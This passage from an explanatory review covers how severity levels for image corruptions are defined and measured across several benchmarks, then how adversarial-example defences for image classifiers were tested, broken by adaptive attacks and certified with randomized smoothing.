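The violation rates probably overstate the problem, since a difference of one question counts as a violation. One question in 532 is 0.19 points, and most of the alterations changed MMMU-Pro accuracy by a point or less. Removing the picture lowered the models' accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues argue that the violations reflect true model behaviour because they fixed the random numbers used in each alteration. That makes the result repeatable, but a different sample of questions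 could still reverse the order of two levels with similar accuracy.

Glass blur is a firmer case, because on both question sets its average harm was greatest at the low level and smallest at the high one. As the level rose, the Qwen models lost 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points on MMBench, and the InternVL models lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. The choice of parameters may be the cause. Glass blur both moves pixels and blurs them, and the published parameters vary only the width of the blur. If the pixels move equally far at every level, a wider blur would smooth over some of the scrambling, and the "high" level would be milder in the way that affects the models' accuracy. Nobody has tested this explanation, but measuring the images would have shown whether the levels were in the right order.

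The same setting can also affect two pictures in opposite ways. Hu and colleagues point out that brightening a dark picture can make its objects easier to see, while brightening an already bright one makes them harder to see.

### Measured change in the image

An obvious remedy is to compare each altered image with its original. The most common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

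$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The unit is the decibel, and a fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. PSNR ignores where the differences lie. The structural similarity index, SSIM, instead compares small regions of the two images for brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when the images are identical.

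*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) applied both measures, and a third based on a neural network's representations, to ImageNet-C-style corruptions. The levels were unevenly spaced, and for some corruption types the measured damage did not rise steadily. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2025) found similar unevenness in four types of image damage. Perceptual severity followed the order of damage strength almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.9987, but equal steps in strength did not produce equal steps in severity.

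If severity levels are unevenly spaced, people reading a graph may mistake a larger change to the image for a breaking point in the model. For example, a model that loses 3 points between levels 2 and 3 may lose 15 between levels 3 and 4 simply because the second step changes the image much more.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, used PSNR and SSIM to set the severity levels. They studied image classifiers that first score a picture on named concepts and then choose a label from those scores, so that a person can inspect the basis for each label. They took four corruption types from ImageNet-C and added six that imitate faulty or obstructed sensors, such as dead pixels, missing scan lines and dust. Using 500 images per dataset, they tuned the six new types, aiming for a PSNR near 25 decibels at level 1 and, at level 5, a PSNR of 12 to 14 decibels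 and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40.

PSNR and SSIM fell at every step for all ten types, but hitting both targets at once was difficult because a single severity setting can't match two measures that respond to different things. On ImageNet, only two of the six new types have a level-5 SSIM inside the intended range. Patch masking, which covers part of the picture, has an SSIM of 0.67, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, has 0.14, although their PSNR is nearly the same. Their SSIM differs because a mask leaves the rest of the picture intact, while scattered noise disturbs the pattern everywhere.

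Zhang and colleagues warn that the same severity level is not equally difficult across corruption types, and their figures support this. The accuracies below are for one of their three models on ImageNet. This model classifies 70% of clean images correctly.

| Corruption | Level | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 24.5 | 0.58 | 54 |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24 |
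| Dead pixels in a regular grid | 3 | 18.3 | 0.49 | 55 |
| Dead pixels at random | 3 | 17.8 | 0.49 | 35 |
| Fog | 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 56 |

By both PSNR and SSIM, the most heavily compressed images are closer to their originals than the least noisy images are, but the model gets fewer than half as many of them right. The two patterns of dead pixels have nearly the same PSNR and SSIM, but the model's accuracy on them differs by 20 points. Light fog has the worst PSNR of the five corruptions because it changes nearly every pixel, but it reduces accuracy the least.

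The calibration still confirms that the image gets measurably worse from one level to the next within each type, which may not be true of the glass blur in VLM-RobustBench. Zhang and colleagues also report averages over all ten types at level 3. These averages are fair for comparing models that saw the same images, but their absolute values depend on how harsh each type is at that level.

### Physical units

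A search-and-rescue team can measure the light at night, but it can't estimate PSNR by looking at the sky. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested programs that look for missing people in drone photographs, using nine corruptions that imitate conditions in floods, wildfires, storms and earthquakes. Each corruption has three levels tied to a declared quantity. An automated check measures that quantity on the same 20 photographs at every level and tests whether the average moves in the right direction, though individual photographs may go the other way.

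The photographs came from two collections. HERIDAL has high-altitude images of wilderness, 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and SARD has frames of staged rescue scenes taken from lower altitude, reduced to 640 by 640. The score is recall, the share of the people in the images that the detector finds. On clean images, the three detectors found 74.5% to 79.2% of the people in HERIDAL and 87.9% to 89.1% of those in SARD.

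The three low-light levels cut exposure by 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops. Each stop halves the light, so level 3 keeps 4.5% of it, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe as dim dusk rather than darkness. The program also adds the kind of noise a camera sensor produces in poor light. At level 3, none of the three detectors found any of the 337 people in HERIDAL or the 1,097 in SARD.

Such a result might come from the detector's confidence threshold. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score and reports those above the threshold, so a failure could look worse than it is if people were still detected but with low scores. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set the threshold once for each detector and collection, on clean images, and kept it fixed under every corruption, because a rescue team has to commit to one before a flight. To check whether the fixed threshold explained the failure, they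 also computed mean average precision, which covers all thresholds. At level 3 it was at most 0.010 for every detector on both collections, so the detections were missing at any threshold.

Physical units make it possible to compare levels across benchmarks. The strongest darkening in VLM-RobustBench uses a factor of 0.1. If this multiplies the stored pixel values, as it does in common image software, the loss is about 7.3 stops, since light rises roughly as the power 2.2 of the stored value. The pictures would then be much darker than those at level 3 of AegisBench, yet the vision-language models lost only 1.6 points, while the detectors in AegisBench lost everything. One reason is surely the task, since answering a question about a whole picture is easier than finding a small figure in a landscape. Noise may be another, because stops measure how dark an image is but not how much of its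 information survives. Darkening alone leaves much of the picture recoverable, whereas noise in a dim image can hide a faint figure. Vinaykumar and Kamasani leave open whether the dimness or the noise makes the detectors fail.

Smoke and dust show the same limit more cleanly, because the detectors and photographs are the same. AegisBench simulates both with a standard model of haze:

$$I = Jt + A(1-t)$$

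Here $J$ is the clear image, $t$ is the share of the scene's light that gets through, and $A$ is the colour of the haze. At level 3, the optical depth, $-\ln\bar t$, where $\bar t$ is the average of $t$, is 1.39 for smoke and 1.43 for dust. The remaining contrast, measured as the standard deviation of brightness, is also nearly identical, at 0.0475 and 0.0489. Yet the detector YOLOv11 found 39.1% of the people in SARD through the smoke and 5.8% through the dust. Every detector did worse in dust than in smoke, on both collections and at all three levels. The simulated dust is brown and grainy and covers the scene less evenly than the smoke, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

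Vinaykumar and Kamasani found no usable image statistic for rain. They tried edge strength, but rain streaks add edges while the accompanying blur takes edges away. They instead set the levels by the number of streaks the program draws (120, 350 and 800 per million pixels) and inspected the results by eye. The rain levels are therefore software settings, as AegisBench states.

#### Size relative to what

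The length of a blur or rain streak in pixels means different things in different images. AegisBench scales these lengths to the frame, so at level 3 the motion blur is 100 pixels long in a HERIDAL photograph and 16 in a SARD frame. Most of the people in both collections are about the same size, with areas between 32×32 and 96×96 pixels, so the blur in HERIDAL is longer than most of the people there are wide. The detectors found at most 0.3% of the people in HERIDAL, against 33% to 48% in SARD, at the same nominal level. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not conclude that blur is more dangerous at high altitude, because they have not run the test with blur scaled to the people. A reader who had not seen the scaling rule might have drawn that conclusion.

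*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting programs, does scale such effects to the subject, using the median spacing between heads in each image. It also sets the levels of rain and snow by comparing them with photographs of real bad weather. It still does not claim that a level is equally difficult across corruption types.

#### A check on real night photographs

AegisBench's levels are physical quantities, but not measurements from actual disasters. To test whether the low-light result holds for real photographs, Vinaykumar and Kamasani took the 300 darkest images from another drone collection and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. Without retraining, YOLOv11 detected 2 of the 759 people in these images.

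This agrees with the simulation but only weakly confirms it. The detector was trained on staged rescue scenes, while the night photographs show city streets under artificial light. It might have missed many of the same people by day, but there was no daytime comparison to check this. A second result is more informative, because improvement in simulated low light did not carry over to real night photographs. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detector further on simulated low light at levels 1 and 2, its recall at level 3 rose from zero to 18.8%, but it found only 4 of the 759 people in the real night photographs.

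### What people can still see

A detector that misses a person in a dark photograph is at fault only if the person is still visible, and we can't tell that from measurements in stops or decibels. The gain from further training shows that some trace of the people remains at level 3 of AegisBench, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not compare the detector with human viewers.

Hu and colleagues make human performance the reference. Their principle is that a vision system should cope with any change that does not affect people's decisions. They first need a measure of the change, and they build it from visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the visual information in the original $x$ survives in the altered image $x'$. The visual change is

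$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if people cannot see the change, or it improves the image}\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A second measure, whether an alteration is visible at all, determines the first case. The scale runs from 0 (no harmful change) to 1 (complete loss of information).

About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment with eight transformations: frost, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, and two kinds of colour change. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then chose "car" or "not car". Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. This produced 40,000 answers on altered ImageNet pictures and the same number on originals.

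Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. For frost, people's accuracy held until the visual change passed 0.84, which is the limit of the human-tolerated range for correctness preservation. Their agreement with their own answers on the originals held until 0.91, the limit for prediction preservation. By this measure, people recognised cars about as well when frost left only 16% of the visual information.

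| Transformation | Limit for correctness | Limit for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For correctness, these limits range from 0.48 to 0.98 across transformations. They would be about the same if equal visual change meant equal difficulty for people. So even a measure designed to follow human perception does not put different types of damage on a common scale of difficulty.

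The limits also depend on the task and the images. People can recognise a car from very little visual information, but much less frost would stop them from reading its number plate. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, the limit for frost was only 0.61. Each limit marks the point where a drop becomes statistically significant, so a larger experiment could detect smaller drops and would tend to produce a narrower range.

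Hu and colleagues compared these ranges with the severity levels in ImageNet-C. The brightness levels go beyond what people tolerate, while the Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost levels do not reach that limit. A model that performs well at level 5 frost has therefore not been tested on the heaviest frost that people can handle, and a model that fails at level 5 brightness may be failing where people also fail.

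They then tested 13 image classifiers on changes within the human-tolerated range, and none met either requirement with 95% confidence. This result makes the classifiers look worse than they were, because passing required a statistically clear margin above targets that were close to 100%. For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, the target accuracy was 99.53% and the required margin was about 1.0 point (1.645 times the reported standard deviation of 0.61 points). At that level of uncertainty, the classifier needed 100.5% accuracy on the noisy pictures to pass. It scored 99.08%, less than half a point below the target.

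The sizes of the shortfalls are more informative than the verdict. On ImageNet images, most were under half a percentage point, though the task was only to tell cars from other things. Some were much larger on CIFAR-10, where one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated. The rankings also changed, with the same classifier coming first of seven on the benchmark's JPEG images but fifth by how much accuracy it lost within the range that people tolerate.

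In a larger study, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, dispensed with numbered levels. They collected about 70,000 answers on altered pictures from 7,718 people, using 14 corruptions and 16 classes. If $a(v)$ is the accuracy at visual change $v$, their score is the area under the curve:

$$\mathcal{R}_a=\int_0^1 a(v)\,dv$$

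Equal amounts of visual change thus count equally, even if the software settings are unevenly spaced. The index comparing a model with people is $1-A^{h>m}/A^h$, where $A^h$ is the area under the human curve and $A^{h>m}$ is the area between the human and model curves, counted only where people do better. A model's lead on mildly damaged pictures therefore doesn't offset its failures on badly damaged ones. No model matched people in both accuracy and consistency over the whole range.

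Equal weighting is a choice, and Shen and colleagues note that a user in the Arctic might want heavy snow to count for more. Their measure is also limited by VIF, which applies only to changes in pixel values and not to geometric changes such as rotation. Stretching and resampling did the most harm in VLM-RobustBench, so the human-based scale does not cover some of the alterations for which a reference is most needed.

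### What a severity scale must state

A usable description of a severity level gives the exact settings and the quantity that the level is supposed to follow, measured on stated images, with its spread as well as its average. For effects that have a length, it also gives the size of the image and of the relevant objects. For a detector, it adds the threshold and how the tester chose it. For example, level 3 of AegisBench's low light reduces the light by 4.47 stops and adds sensor noise at published settings. The HERIDAL frames are 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, the people in them are mostly 32 to 96 pixels across, and each detector keeps the threshold chosen on clean images. A reader can compare these conditions with a particular camera and the light on a particular evening. The description still lacks a measure of how well human viewers perform on the same images.

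Whoever defines the scale must also state which comparisons it supports. At a minimum, higher levels should be more severe within each corruption type, and a tester can check this on the images before running any model. Showing that the steps between levels are equal requires a separate measurement. Equal difficulty across types is a much stronger claim, and none of the measures here (PSNR, SSIM, contrast, optical depth or visual change) supports it. A tester who wants to make that claim has to calibrate on performance, adjusting each type until a reference model or group of people does equally badly on all of them. The level then describes difficulty for that reference, and the types may still differ in difficulty for another model.

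Reports should give results separately for each corruption type and severity level, and include false alarms where they matter. On SARD, simulated water glare at level 3 left one detector with a recall of 0.629. That seems tolerable compared with the failures in the dark, but the detector's false alarms rose from 33 to 655, and a rescue team would have had to check each one.

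## Image-classifier defences: bounded attacks, tested and certified

Unlike fog or dust, an attacker's change to a picture targets a particular classifier, and it often causes a wrong label even when people can't see the change. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a method of building classifiers that resist such pictures a defence. They have published many defences over the past decade, and other researchers have broken many of them, often with tools that already existed when the defence was published. Most of the broken defences failed because their designers had tested them too weakly.

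### What a norm bound allows

A picture reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Image files usually store each number as one of 256 grey levels, so a step of one level is 1/255. Most tests let the attacker add any list of changes $\delta$ whose size stays within a bound $\epsilon$. A norm is a rule for measuring that size. The two most common are the largest-change norm and the Euclidean norm:

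$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. The usual largest-change bound for these pictures is 8/255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight grey levels. Changing them all by eight gives a Euclidean norm of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.74$, which exceeds the usual Euclidean bound of 0.5. The Euclidean bound does allow the attacker to change a single value by 127 grey levels, far more than the largest-change bound permits. If a Euclidean change of 0.5 is spread evenly, each value moves by only 2.3 levels.

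Robustness in one norm therefore need not carry over to another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 20 CIFAR-10 models in several norms, including the sum of all the changes, for which the usual bound is 12. The table shows three of these models, each trained by its developers to resist attacks in one norm.

| Norm used in training | Accuracy (%), largest change up to 8/255 | Accuracy (%), Euclidean norm up to 0.5 | Accuracy (%), sum of changes up to 12 |
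|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 66.5 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Euclidean | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| Sum of changes | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

"Accurate on 66.5% of attacked images" and "accurate on 9.1%" are both true of the model in the first row.

The ranking of models also depends on the size of the bound. At a Euclidean bound of 0.5, one model in the study got 71.1% of the images right and another 58.9%, but at larger bounds the second model did better. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean bound, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Models with similar accuracy can change places easily, so this count exaggerates how much the models differ, but it still shows that a ranking at one bound may not hold at another. Carlini and colleagues recommended in their 2019 guidelines that designers plot accuracy against the size of the bound, up to the point where the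 attack always succeeds.

### Rules for a fair test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under a maximum change of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone can try to refute this claim by altering the test images within that bound and counting the errors. They couldn't do this if the claim left out the norm, the bound or the attacker's access.

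A precise claim also protects the designers. Suppose they claim robustness up to a Euclidean norm of 1.5, and a critic fools the classifier with changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 picture, such changes can have a Euclidean norm of 5.5, far beyond the claimed limit. An attack that large does not refute the claim, but Carlini and colleagues consider it useful, since it may show that the defence has little practical value.

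Carlini and colleagues say that designers must assume the attacker knows how their defence works. The rule comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that the method is public and only the key is secret. A defence may keep secrets that, like a key, the defender can easily replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work out by sending inputs to the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

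The test also should not restrict a white-box attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A query budget is different, because an operator can limit how many pictures a black-box attacker submits.

Within these rules, designers have to attack their own defence as hard as they can. Running existing attacks on their default settings is not enough, because their creators tuned them against earlier defences. If such an attack succeeds, it refutes the claim, but if it fails, it may simply not suit the new defence. Only the failure of an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, gives good reason to think that later attackers will fail too. Even then, the designers have not shown that no attack works, and a single successful one would refute their claim.

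When designers run several attacks, they should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it, because an attacker can use a different attack on each image.

Carlini and colleagues add a long checklist of common mistakes but warn against following it blindly, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences at the time failed at least one.

### Masked gradients

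The usual white-box attack works by small steps. The gradient of the loss shows, for each value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would make the classifier's error worse. Projected gradient descent moves every value a small distance $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, brings the picture back inside the bound if it has left it, and repeats:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i,y))\big)$$

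The attack can fail even when pictures that fool the classifier exist within the bound, because the gradient may be missing or point in a useless direction. Researchers call this a masked gradient. The classifier then looks robust, but an attacker could still find those pictures with another method.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested, shows how this happens. It replaces each value in the picture with a row of digits. With ten digits, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the value usually leaves the digits unchanged and occasionally flips one, so an attack has no slope to follow. The designers wrote their own attack for the encoded pictures. Against it, the classifier kept 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples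 generated during training.

Athalye and colleagues computed the classifier's answer with the real encoding and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. Accuracy fell to 0% with the encoding alone and to 30% with the encoding and adversarial training combined. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust. This is probably because the classifier had trained against the designers' weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

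In the original test, adversarial examples made for a different model reduced the combined defence to 67% accuracy, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. This was already a warning sign, because the white-box attack uses more information and should have done at least as much damage.

Other signs of a faulty attack follow from similar reasoning:

- Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step.
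- Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger bound should never make the attack less successful.
- With a largest change of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence resizes and pads each picture at random, the gradient for one random choice may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, which the designers of one such defence had called computationally impossible. A third problem is that long chains of computation can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. This happened with PixelDefend, which tries to clean each picture before classifying it. A simple approximation of the cleaning step was again enough to get round the defence.

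### Two rounds of re-testing

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. (The designers of one had proposed it as a way to describe adversarial examples rather than as a defence.) Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues reported breaking six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and one partly, leaving 55%. They did not refute the claims for the other two, which used adversarial training.

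Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although the designers of nearly all had used adaptive attacks. Many had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

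The k-Winners-Take-All defence sets all but the largest values in each network layer to zero, which makes the classifier's scores jump at the slightest change to the picture. Its designers tested it with attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 steps, and at each one they smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture.

Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to a picture and rejecting it if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. This method easily catches standard attacks. Some make the classifier far too confident, and others stop just beyond the point where the label changes, so that a little noise changes it back. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. With one source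 of noise, the detector caught only 17% of the altered pictures. It caught none when they also made the scores match under noise.

| Defence | Designers' figure (%) | After re-testing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| *The Odds are Odd* (share of attacks detected) | 71.4 | 0 |

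All five rows use a maximum change of about 8/255. The second row is for ImageNet and the others are for CIFAR-10, so the rows cannot be compared with one another.

One of the 13 defences drew random numbers while classifying, and this randomness alone made it mislabel an unaltered test picture 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could simply resubmit the unaltered picture until the label came out wrong, and a test that runs each picture once would not reveal this weakness.

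Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, although they did not drop any after seeing the results. We therefore cannot infer from 13 failures out of 13 what share of all published defences would fail. But the failures are strong evidence that an adaptive test by a defence's own designers is not enough. Independent re-tests were rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that researchers wrote ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-tested them.

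Re-testing also depends on working code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, selected 211 papers that described image defences and linked to code, but got only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, not from errors in the research. They then asked language-model agents to break the working defences. The best agent broke 21% of them, but this result dates from early 2025 and is little guide to what today's models can do. They also counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had already shown to be ineffective. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, warn that research on language-model defences may repeat this history.

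### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since each defence needs its own. But comparing many defences requires a common test. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published one in 2020, called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. A third looks for the nearest point where the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, searches without using gradients and so offers some protection against gradient masking. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a response to the 2019 guidelines.

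RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still calls AutoAttack its standard tool. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models on the leaderboard and compared their accuracy on clean images with that of ordinary models. The last column below covers the 90 models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model of exactly the same design.

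| Pictures and bound | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy under attack (%) | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, largest change 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, largest change 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

On the most popular track, CIFAR-10 under the largest-change bound, an attack may change every value in a picture by up to eight grey levels. The most robust model on this track classifies 75.28% of attacked pictures and 93.6% of clean ones correctly. The newest CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel found date from 2024.

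Accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower it. To check how much lower it might go, Scionis and colleagues built their own sets of attacks, using up to 12,000 passes through the model per picture, and ran them on 30 models. For the largest-change norm, their attacks found hardly anything that AutoAttack had missed, and AutoAttack did slightly better on 17 of the models. Their attacks were stronger in the Euclidean norm, where they lowered one ImageNet model's accuracy from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%.

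The leaderboard's figures are probably close to the truth for adversarially trained models under the largest-change bound, but this is much less certain for new kinds of defence. All the attacks that Scionis and colleagues used follow gradients, so they would share the weakness that misled earlier designers. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of defence it admits and accepts results from other researchers' adaptive attacks.

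Adversarial training has performed better in these tests than any other approach, but mainly against the kind of attack used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, and finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### A proof instead of an attack

A certificate proves that no change within a given bound can alter the classifier's answer for a particular picture. The share of pictures with a correct and certified answer is a lower limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, and the accuracy measured under an actual attack is an upper limit. Schwinn and colleagues point out that the gap between the two is often wide.

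Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, produced certificates for networks large enough to classify ImageNet pictures. Their method needs to know nothing about how the network works. It takes any base classifier $f$, adds random noise to the picture many times, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. The noise added to each value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The result is a new, smoothed classifier:

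$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

#### Deriving the radius

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and $f$ labels at least a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$ as A. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the picture, every noisy copy shifts by $\delta$. The smoothed classifier still outputs A as long as $f$ labels more than half of the shifted copies as A. Since we know nothing else about $f$, we have to assume the worst-case classifier consistent with $p$.

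The least favourable classifier gives the label A to the points that become rarest when the cloud moves. At a point $z$, the move multiplies the density of the cloud by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$, and it increases with that distance. The worst-case classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and it outputs B beyond the boundary and A elsewhere.

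In the direction of $\delta$, the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For A to have probability $p$, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the share of copies with label A becomes

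$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is more than one half exactly as long as the centre has not reached the boundary. The answer is therefore safe for every change with

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With more than two classes, the same formula holds if we treat all the other classes together as B. Cohen and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a larger radius would require knowing more about $f$.

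#### How large the radius is

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them moves each by $1.16/\sqrt{150528}\approx 0.003$, or about three quarters of a grey level. The certificate also covers a change that takes a single value from black to full brightness. But it does not cover the standard ImageNet attack in the largest-change norm, which can move every value by four grey levels. Moving them all that far gives a Euclidean norm of 6.1, more than five times the certified radius.

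More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet:

| Euclidean radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct and certified (%) | Correct without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

For comparison, the best of the ten ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues attacked kept 31.3% accuracy at a Euclidean bound of 3.0. The certified result used different models and test images, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the gap between proof and attack for any one model. Part of the difference may be real robustness that smoothing cannot prove, and part may be weaknesses that no attack has found yet.

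### What a certificate must report

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classified 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the most common label. They then classified 100,000 new copies and computed a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. This bound replaces $p$ in the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. They set the error probability to 0.001, so the chance of issuing a false certificate is at most one in a thousand for each picture.

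The number of samples limits the certified radius. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/n}$. With 100 copies that is 0.933, so at $\sigma=0.5$ the radius can't exceed 0.75, however robust the classifier is. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to about 1.91. The original paper mistakenly lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with $\sigma=0.5$. That radius is impossible at the paper's sample size, so the figure probably belongs to a higher noise level.

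A reader therefore needs to know the norm, the radius, the noise level, the number of samples, the error probability and the treatment of abstentions. With these details, the second row of the table would read: "On 500 ImageNet test pictures, with $\sigma=0.5$, the procedure gave 37% the right label and a Euclidean radius of at least 1.0. It used 100 noisy copies of each picture to choose the label and 100,000 to bound the label's probability. The error probability was 0.001 per picture, and abstentions counted as failures." Because there were only 500 pictures, the share for ImageNet as a whole could easily be four points higher or lower.

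The classifier in use may not behave exactly like the certified one. Certifying an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, so an operator would normally use far fewer noisy copies for everyday predictions. With 100 copies a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but at $\sigma=0.25$ the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make the sampled classifier abstain often, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the two leading labels almost level. The proof rules out a different answer from the ideal smoothed classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that the sampled classifier will answer, which is a problem for an operator who needs an answer every time.

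The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, and only to the picture for which it was computed. Carlini and colleagues stress that such proofs do not cover pictures outside the test set, so even certified accuracy is an estimate for new pictures. Like any stability result, the certificate does not show that the label is right. It also does not cover a rotation, shift or lighting change that alters the picture by more than the certified radius in Euclidean norm, even if people would hardly notice the difference.

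### Whether norm bounds are worth testing

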